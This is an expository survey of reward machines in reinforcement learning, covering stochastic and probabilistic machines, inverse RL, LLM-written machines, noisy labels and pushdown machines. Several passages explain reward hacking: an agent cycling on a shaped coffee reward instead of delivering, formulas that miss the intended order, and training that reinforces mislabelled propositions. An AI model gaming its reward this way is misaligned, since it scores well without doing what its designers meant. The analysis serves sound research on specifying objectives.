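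The size of the environment mattered less than how easily the agent could produce the labels. If the labels described the agent's own actions, such as moving north, the agent could produce any sequence at will, and a larger environment made little difference. If some labels became very rare as the environment grew, the algorithm had trouble learning the correct machine. A history without data is compatible with every other history, so the algorithm can't distinguish a sequence the agent hasn't tried from one that is impossible. A suggested remedy is to add an oracle that could tell the algorithm whether a sequence is possible.

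They describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. The experiments do not compare the algorithm with other methods or test it on a large problem.

### When the reward values are noisy

A PRM has a finite list of possible rewards, so it does not suit rewards that vary continuously, such as a market price. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, first published in a shorter version in 2022, Corazza, Gavran and Neider keep the transitions deterministic and make the rewards random. Each transition outputs a probability distribution over an interval, and the agent's reward is a sample from it. In their mining task, an agent sells gold for about 1 or platinum for about 1.1, and the exact price varies.

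The agent must know in advance how far a reward can be from its average, a bound called ε. The algorithm uses a constraint solver to find the smallest reward machine whose average rewards are within ε of the observed ones. The machine only needs the correct averages, because two machines with the same average rewards have the same best policy.

The method also assumes that the noise in one reward cannot completely hide another reward with a different average. The weak-coffee task breaks this assumption. A delivery can earn 0 or 1, so ε is 0.5, and an interval of that radius around 0.5 also contains the constant reward of 0 that the agent earns everywhere else. A stochastic reward machine also has deterministic transitions, so chance cannot affect what happens later. A PRM can send the agent back for a fresh cup after a rejected delivery and end the task after an accepted one, but a stochastic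 reward machine must move to the same node in both cases.

### Guarantees when the machine is known

Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, prove the kind of finite-time guarantee that the PRM paper lacks, but for an easier problem. Their agent is given the PRM and has to learn only how the environment responds to its actions. They consider this assumption natural because people usually write the reward function.

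Their example is a warehouse robot that fetches and delivers items, with a 20% chance that an item is not ready and a 10% chance that the delivery point is occupied. They measure regret, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. For O environment states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, regret grows as √(HOAT), up to logarithmic factors, once T is large enough.

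This leading term does not depend on the number of nodes. A standard algorithm that treats the product as an unfamiliar MDP has worst-case regret of at least order √(HQOAT), where Q is the number of nodes, so a 25-node machine would multiply this bound by five. Lin and Zhang avoid the extra factor because their agent already knows how the machine moves between nodes, and what it learns about a square applies at every node.

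The simple form of the bound requires T to be at least H³O³A². For a 4-by-4 grid with four actions and episodes of 20 steps, that is about 524 million steps. The result also doesn't bound how long an agent needs to learn an unknown PRM.

### Learning the objective with a model of the environment

Velasquez also co-authored *Active Grammatical Inference for Non-Markovian Planning* (Topper, Atia and colleagues, 2022), in which the objective is hidden but the environment is known. The agent has a full model of how its actions change the environment, but not of the reward, which is deterministic and either 0 or 1. To answer a membership query, the agent searches the model for a route to the first label in the query, then from there to the second, and so on.

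They prove that the same question is NP-complete if the agent must always take the same action in the same state. The problem then probably has no fast general solution. Such an agent could not fetch coffee from a dead end and come back, because it would have to move in opposite directions from the same squares. The temporary reward machines in the PRM paper avoid this restriction by letting the agent act differently once the machine has moved to the next node.

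Over 20 runs on each of three tasks, the planning method always learned the correct automaton. An earlier reinforcement learning method based on L* did so in every run of the coffee task, 85% of runs of an office patrol task and 5% of runs of a spear-building task. Topper and colleagues attribute the planning method's advantage to extra equivalence checks, which test every sequence of up to five labels. The agent can run these checks easily because it has a model.

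### Learning from an expert's behavior

Sometimes the agent sees no rewards, only an expert doing the task. Inferring a reward from the expert's behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) use it to infer a deterministic reward machine.

The method assumes that the expert usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Under a candidate machine R, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's value in the product of the environment and R, and a larger α means fewer mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities over the demonstration measures how well R explains it. The method combines this measure with a prior that favors simple machines, in which most transitions earn 0 and stay in the same node. It then searches for a better machine by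 changing a few transitions at random. It keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse machine to avoid getting stuck.

They tested the method on three grid tasks. In the first, the expert must reach a charging station, avoiding lava and drying off if it gets wet. The second is the ordinary coffee task, and the third offers weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2. The table shows the average reward per episode for the expert and for an agent trained on the inferred machine.

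| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could outperform the expert because the expert's behavior was deliberately noisy, while the agent fully optimized the inferred reward. The method requires the number of nodes, the possible reward values and the labels in advance.

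In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) replace membership queries with comparisons, in which a teacher says which of two sequences is better or that they are equally good. The algorithm fills the L* table with unknowns and uses the comparisons to constrain them. It finds the smallest correct machine in a polynomial number of queries if the teacher is consistent and gives the correct value for each counterexample.

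In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove the need for labels as well. Their method infers a deterministic reward machine and its labelling function from the states that an expert visits and the probabilities of its actions. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. A solver then looks for labels and transitions that satisfy all these constraints.

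They prove that histories of up to |S|u² steps contain all the constraints the solver needs, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For a 100-square grid and at most three nodes, that is 900 steps. The number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so they developed a version that asks the expert only for selected extensions. Even with complete data, the method may not recover the original machine, because different combinations of machine and labels can produce the same behavior.

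## How far does an automaton help to specify what an AI should do?

When people know what they want an agent to do, they can write the automaton themselves. In 2021, Velasquez and colleagues argued that automata mitigate three problems with artificial rewards designed by hand: human error, suboptimal behavior, and a greater risk of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer meant.

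### The case for automata

The coffee task shows how a hand-made reward can go wrong. Suppose a designer tries to help the agent by giving it a reward of 0.2 each time it steps onto the coffee square, while delivery earns 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, an agent on the coffee square can step off and back on forever, for a return of about 0.95. If the office is ten moves away, delivering the coffee gives a return of only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the agent does better by never delivering it.

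If the designer attaches the 0.2 reward to the reward machine's transition from "no coffee" to "carrying coffee", the agent can collect it only once, because no transition leads back to "no coffee". In the tree-search papers, the designer doesn't have to choose this number, because the search calculates each transition's value from past successes.

Automata have other advantages over ordinary reward code. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) argues that temporal logic makes an agent's goals easier to reason about and maintain. Software can also decide whether two DFAs accept the same sequences and, if they don't, find a sequence that only one of them accepts. No general procedure can do this for two arbitrary programs. The same automaton can be reused in a new environment if somebody supplies a labelling function for that environment.

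However, the 2022 experiments by Velasquez and colleagues did not test the claim about reward hacking. They measured rewards and episode lengths, and a team earned its reward whenever its automaton accepted, so a team that satisfied the automaton in an unintended way would have counted as successful. Testing the claim would require separately judging whether each episode achieved what the designers meant, and comparing the results with those of agents trained on hand-made rewards.

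Even if the claim is right, it applies only to the intermediate rewards. Somebody still has to choose the propositions, build the labelling function and write a formula that matches what the AI is meant to do.

### Removing the hand-tuned numbers

A designer who uses an automaton for shaping often still decides how much each transition is worth. In their work on automaton feedback, Alinejad and colleagues, who include Velasquez, use the automaton only to rank attempts at a task. The method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the automaton in place of the human raters. It scores an attempt τ as

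score(τ) = w_s N(τ) − w_d d(τ)

N is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and d is its final distance from the next one. A neural network then learns a reward function that gives the higher-scoring attempt in each pair a larger total reward, by at least a set margin. The agent trains on this reward. In the "dynamic" version, the agent then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

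The designer still has to choose the weights w_s and w_d. Suppose one attempt completes two subgoals and stops 8 squares from the next, while another completes one and stops 1 square away. With w_s = 20 and w_d = 1, the scores are 32 and 19. With w_s = 5, they are 2 and 4, which reverses the ranking. But the weights only have to rank attempts correctly, which is easier than finding the right rewards. On a 7-by-7 grid, two squares are at most 12 moves apart if nothing blocks the way, so with any w_s above 12w_d, an attempt that completes more subgoals always scores higher.

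The team tested the method in six simulated environments, including a warehouse where a robot fetches a scanner, scans a zone, returns the scanner, and collects and delivers an item. One baseline used a hand-written reward that gave 3 points for each subgoal reached in order, −1 for one out of order, 9 for finishing correctly, −3 for reaching the final goal too early and −0.1 per step. Another used a reward machine that gave 1 point for each transition towards the goal. In the warehouse and in a mountain-driving task, agents trained with either version of automaton feedback earned more reward per step than all the baselines. In the four grid worlds, they were competitive or better.

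Alinejad and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent learns a nearly optimal policy for the true objective. One assumption is that whenever the automaton-based method ranks one attempt above another, the higher-ranked attempt is better on the true objective by at least some minimum amount. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply when the automaton describes the wrong task.

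These environments are all much simpler than the settings in which people use language models, but Alinejad and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which a different team, Yang and colleagues, used automaton-based controllers in fine-tuning language models.

Adalat and Belardinelli provide intermediate rewards in another way, by replacing true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. The value of "eventually A" is the highest value A reaches, the value of "always A" is the lowest, and the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two. If the value of the label "at the office" rises gradually as the agent approaches, the reward for "eventually at the office" rises too. In their experiments, these graded rewards did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and better in some environments. But somebody has to decide how quickly the label's value should rise, so some of the tuning is now done in the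 labelling function instead of the reward.

### A formula that leaves out the order

The 2022 paper contains an example of how easily a formula can miss its author's intention. In the game of infiltrators and guards, the infiltrators must first get a key and then open a chest. Proposition k₁ or k₂ is true when infiltrator 1 or 2 holds a key, and c₁ or c₂ when that infiltrator has obtained a chest. If K stands for k₁ ∨ k₂ (at least one of them is true) and C for c₁ ∨ c₂, the printed formula is

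F(K) ∧ (F(K) U F(C))

The second half, F(K) U F(C), does not require the team to get the key first. A formula φ U ψ is true immediately if ψ is already true, because φ only has to hold at the steps before ψ does. F(C) is true at the first step of any episode in which the team opens a chest. If the team never opens one, F(C) is never true and the "until" fails. So F(K) U F(C) means the same as F(C), and the whole formula reduces to F(K) ∧ F(C), which requires the team to get a key and open a chest in either order.

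The formula F(K ∧ F(C)) expresses the intended order, and the automaton in the paper's last figure matches it. The automaton's three nodes represent no key yet, key obtained, and chest opened. If a chest label arrives before any key, the automaton stays in the first node. An automaton for the printed formula would need a fourth node, for a team that has opened a chest but not yet found a key.

The error makes no difference in this game because the infiltrators need a key to unlock a chest, so the fourth node is unreachable and both automata give the same rewards. In a new environment with unlocked chests, though, the printed formula would also reward a team that opened a chest first and picked up a key afterwards, because it relies on the game's rules to enforce the order.

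Even the corrected formula depends on the labels. If C is true only at the moment when an infiltrator opens a chest, F(K ∧ F(C)) rejects "chest, then key". If C stays true afterwards, K and C are both true when the team picks up the key, so the formula accepts that sequence.

The guards' objective has a similar problem. Its formula is G(F(sc₁)) ∧ G(F(sc₂)) ∧ F(i₁) ∧ F(i₂), where sc₁ and sc₂ mean that a guard can see chest 1 or 2, and i₁ and i₂ mean that a guard can see infiltrator 1 or 2. On a finite sequence, G(F(sc₁)) only requires chest 1 to be in view at the last step, whereas on an endless one it would require seeing the chest again and again. The formula therefore requires both chests to be in view at the end, but the automaton in the figure accepts either one. The automaton also does not count a sighting of infiltrator 2 until the guards have seen infiltrator 1, although the formula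 allows either order. The game's rules do not remove these differences, so who wins could depend on whether the formula or the automaton is used.

An equivalence check would reveal the infiltrators' mismatch by returning a sequence such as "chest, key", but it needs a second version to compare with the first. With only the formula, someone would have to think to ask whether the chest can come before the key.

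### Machines written by a language model

People who do not write temporal logic could describe the task in ordinary language and let a language model write the reward machine. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks in three simulated domains: a grid world, a robot arm and a first-person 3D world. One instruction was to visit all six objects in a grid, red before blue and blue before green. The model, Gemma-4-31B, listed propositions for each domain and then wrote a reward machine for each task.

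The researchers ran this ten times per task and compared each machine with one written by an expert. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to the expert's on every sequence of labels, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions instead of writing its own, all 120 machines were correct.

This is a strong result for clear instructions. But the descriptions explicitly stated the order and the forbidden objects, so the test provides little evidence about how a model would handle instructions that leave something out. A model could faithfully translate "get a key and open a chest" as F(K) ∧ F(C) and still miss the intended order.

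### Refining a specification that is too coarse

A formula can also be correct but too vague to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that narrows such specifications automatically. It works with tasks built from steps of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one". When an agent succeeds too rarely at a step, AutoSpec examines its attempts and tries four repairs in turn:

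1. Shrink the target region to the part the agent has reached, or enlarge the region to avoid.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along successful routes.
3. Keep only the starting positions from which the agent tends to succeed.
4. Send the agent through another region already named in the specification.

In one test with nine rooms, the target region included a blocked room that the agent could not escape. AutoSpec removed that room from the target, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In another test, adding a waypoint raised the success rate from 20% to 90%. On randomly generated layouts of 100 rooms, the success rate was about 60% with AutoSpec and 20% without it, but AutoSpec increased average computing time from about 240 to 390 seconds.

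AutoSpec's repairs need some successful attempts to work from. AutoSpec helped one learning algorithm, DIRL, which explores the steps of a task systematically, but failed with another, LSTS, which spread its effort across all the steps and never completed the later ones.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any behavior satisfying AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original. AutoSpec therefore cannot replace the task with an easier one, but it also cannot restore a good behavior that the original wrongly excludes. It also does not look for bad behavior that the original wrongly allows. Given the infiltrators' formula and a world with unlocked chests, it might narrow the task to opening a chest first, if that were easier for agents.

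### When the labels are wrong

All these methods depend on the labelling function, and a single false label can leave an automaton in the wrong node for the rest of an episode. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the agent a probability for each node instead of a single current node.

In the coffee example, the agent starts almost certain that it has no coffee. When it steps onto a coffee square and its sensor detects coffee, it assigns a probability of only 65% to "carrying coffee" and 35% to "no coffee". Bayes' rule gives these figures for a sensor that is right 99% of the time, if 2 of the grid's 108 squares have coffee. Because so few squares have coffee, about a third of all detections are false alarms.

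Parac, Nodari and colleagues also learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their algorithm, Prob-IRM, searches for a simple machine that explains most of the recorded episodes. Each unexplained episode adds a penalty, so the algorithm can ignore a few that look like sensor errors. It learns a new machine when the current one too often misclassifies an episode's outcome as success, failure or neither. Agents using Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network for memory. But the method assumes that the agent always receives correct information about whether the episode has ended and whether the agent has reached the goal.

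Parac, Ardon and colleagues use a similar approach with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model labels each image with the propositions that are true in it, and the agent keeps a probability for each node. The table compares the success rates of agents trained this way, the best of three methods without a reward machine, and agents trained with the correct labels.

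| Task | Best method without a machine | Machine with model's labels | Machine with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both, then lock them | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| Pick up three balls in order, but no boxes | 18% | 56% | 58% |

The locking task shows how much one unreliable label can lower an agent's success rate. It was the only task that required the model to recognize a closed drawer and window, which it did poorly. The agent succeeded 16% of the time when it trusted every label, 53% when it kept probabilities instead, and 97% when it had correct labels.

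In a separate test, the researchers flipped 2% of the labels in the grid world at random. An agent that tracks five propositions would get about one wrong label every ten steps. On the task with six objects, agents that trusted the labels succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 79% for agents that kept probabilities.

These success rates come from a system that was not fully automatic. The agents trained with propositions and machines written by experts rather than those the language model generated. The researchers also needed some correctly labelled episodes to estimate how often the vision-language model was wrong about each proposition.

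Wrong labels also create a new way to hack the reward. Training reinforces whatever makes the label true, whether the drawer is closed or the model mislabels it as closed. A correct formula cannot prevent this, because the automaton reads only the labels.

### Objectives that need unlimited memory

Besides unlimited counts, a finite automaton cannot represent the objective of finding treasure in a maze of any size and then returning along exactly the same route, since the route can be arbitrarily long.

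*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent item. In the maze, the machine adds each move to the stack as the agent goes to the treasure. On the way back, it checks that each new move reverses the move on top of the stack, then removes the top one.

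An agent that sees the whole stack has too many situations to learn about, because with four directions there are about 1.4 million possible stacks of up to ten moves. But the agent needs only the top item to know which way to go next, which reduces the possibilities to five, including an empty stack. In the experiments, both kinds of agent learned the task in a 5-by-5 maze, but only those restricted to the top item learned it in 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 mazes.

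Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, do not use an explicit automaton. They train one neural network to estimate, from the history so far, whether the agent will satisfy the objective. A second network chooses the actions, using the first network's internal features as its memory of the task.

They tested this on a grid where the agent had to complete one errand n times and then a second errand the same number of times, with a higher reward for a larger n. A finite automaton limited to n = 15 needed 137 nodes, and an agent using it reached n = 2. The new method averaged n = 7.4 over five training runs. Four runs reached n = 9, and one got stuck at n = 1.

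The drawback is that people can no longer read the agent's memory of the task as a diagram or compare it with another automaton. Brozovich and colleagues trained a classifier that recovered the correct automaton node from the network's internal state 94% of the time on this task, but they needed the true automaton to train it. Their method still needs a formal rule to judge whether each finished episode satisfied the objective, so a mistake in that rule would mislead the agent just as a mistake in a formula would.
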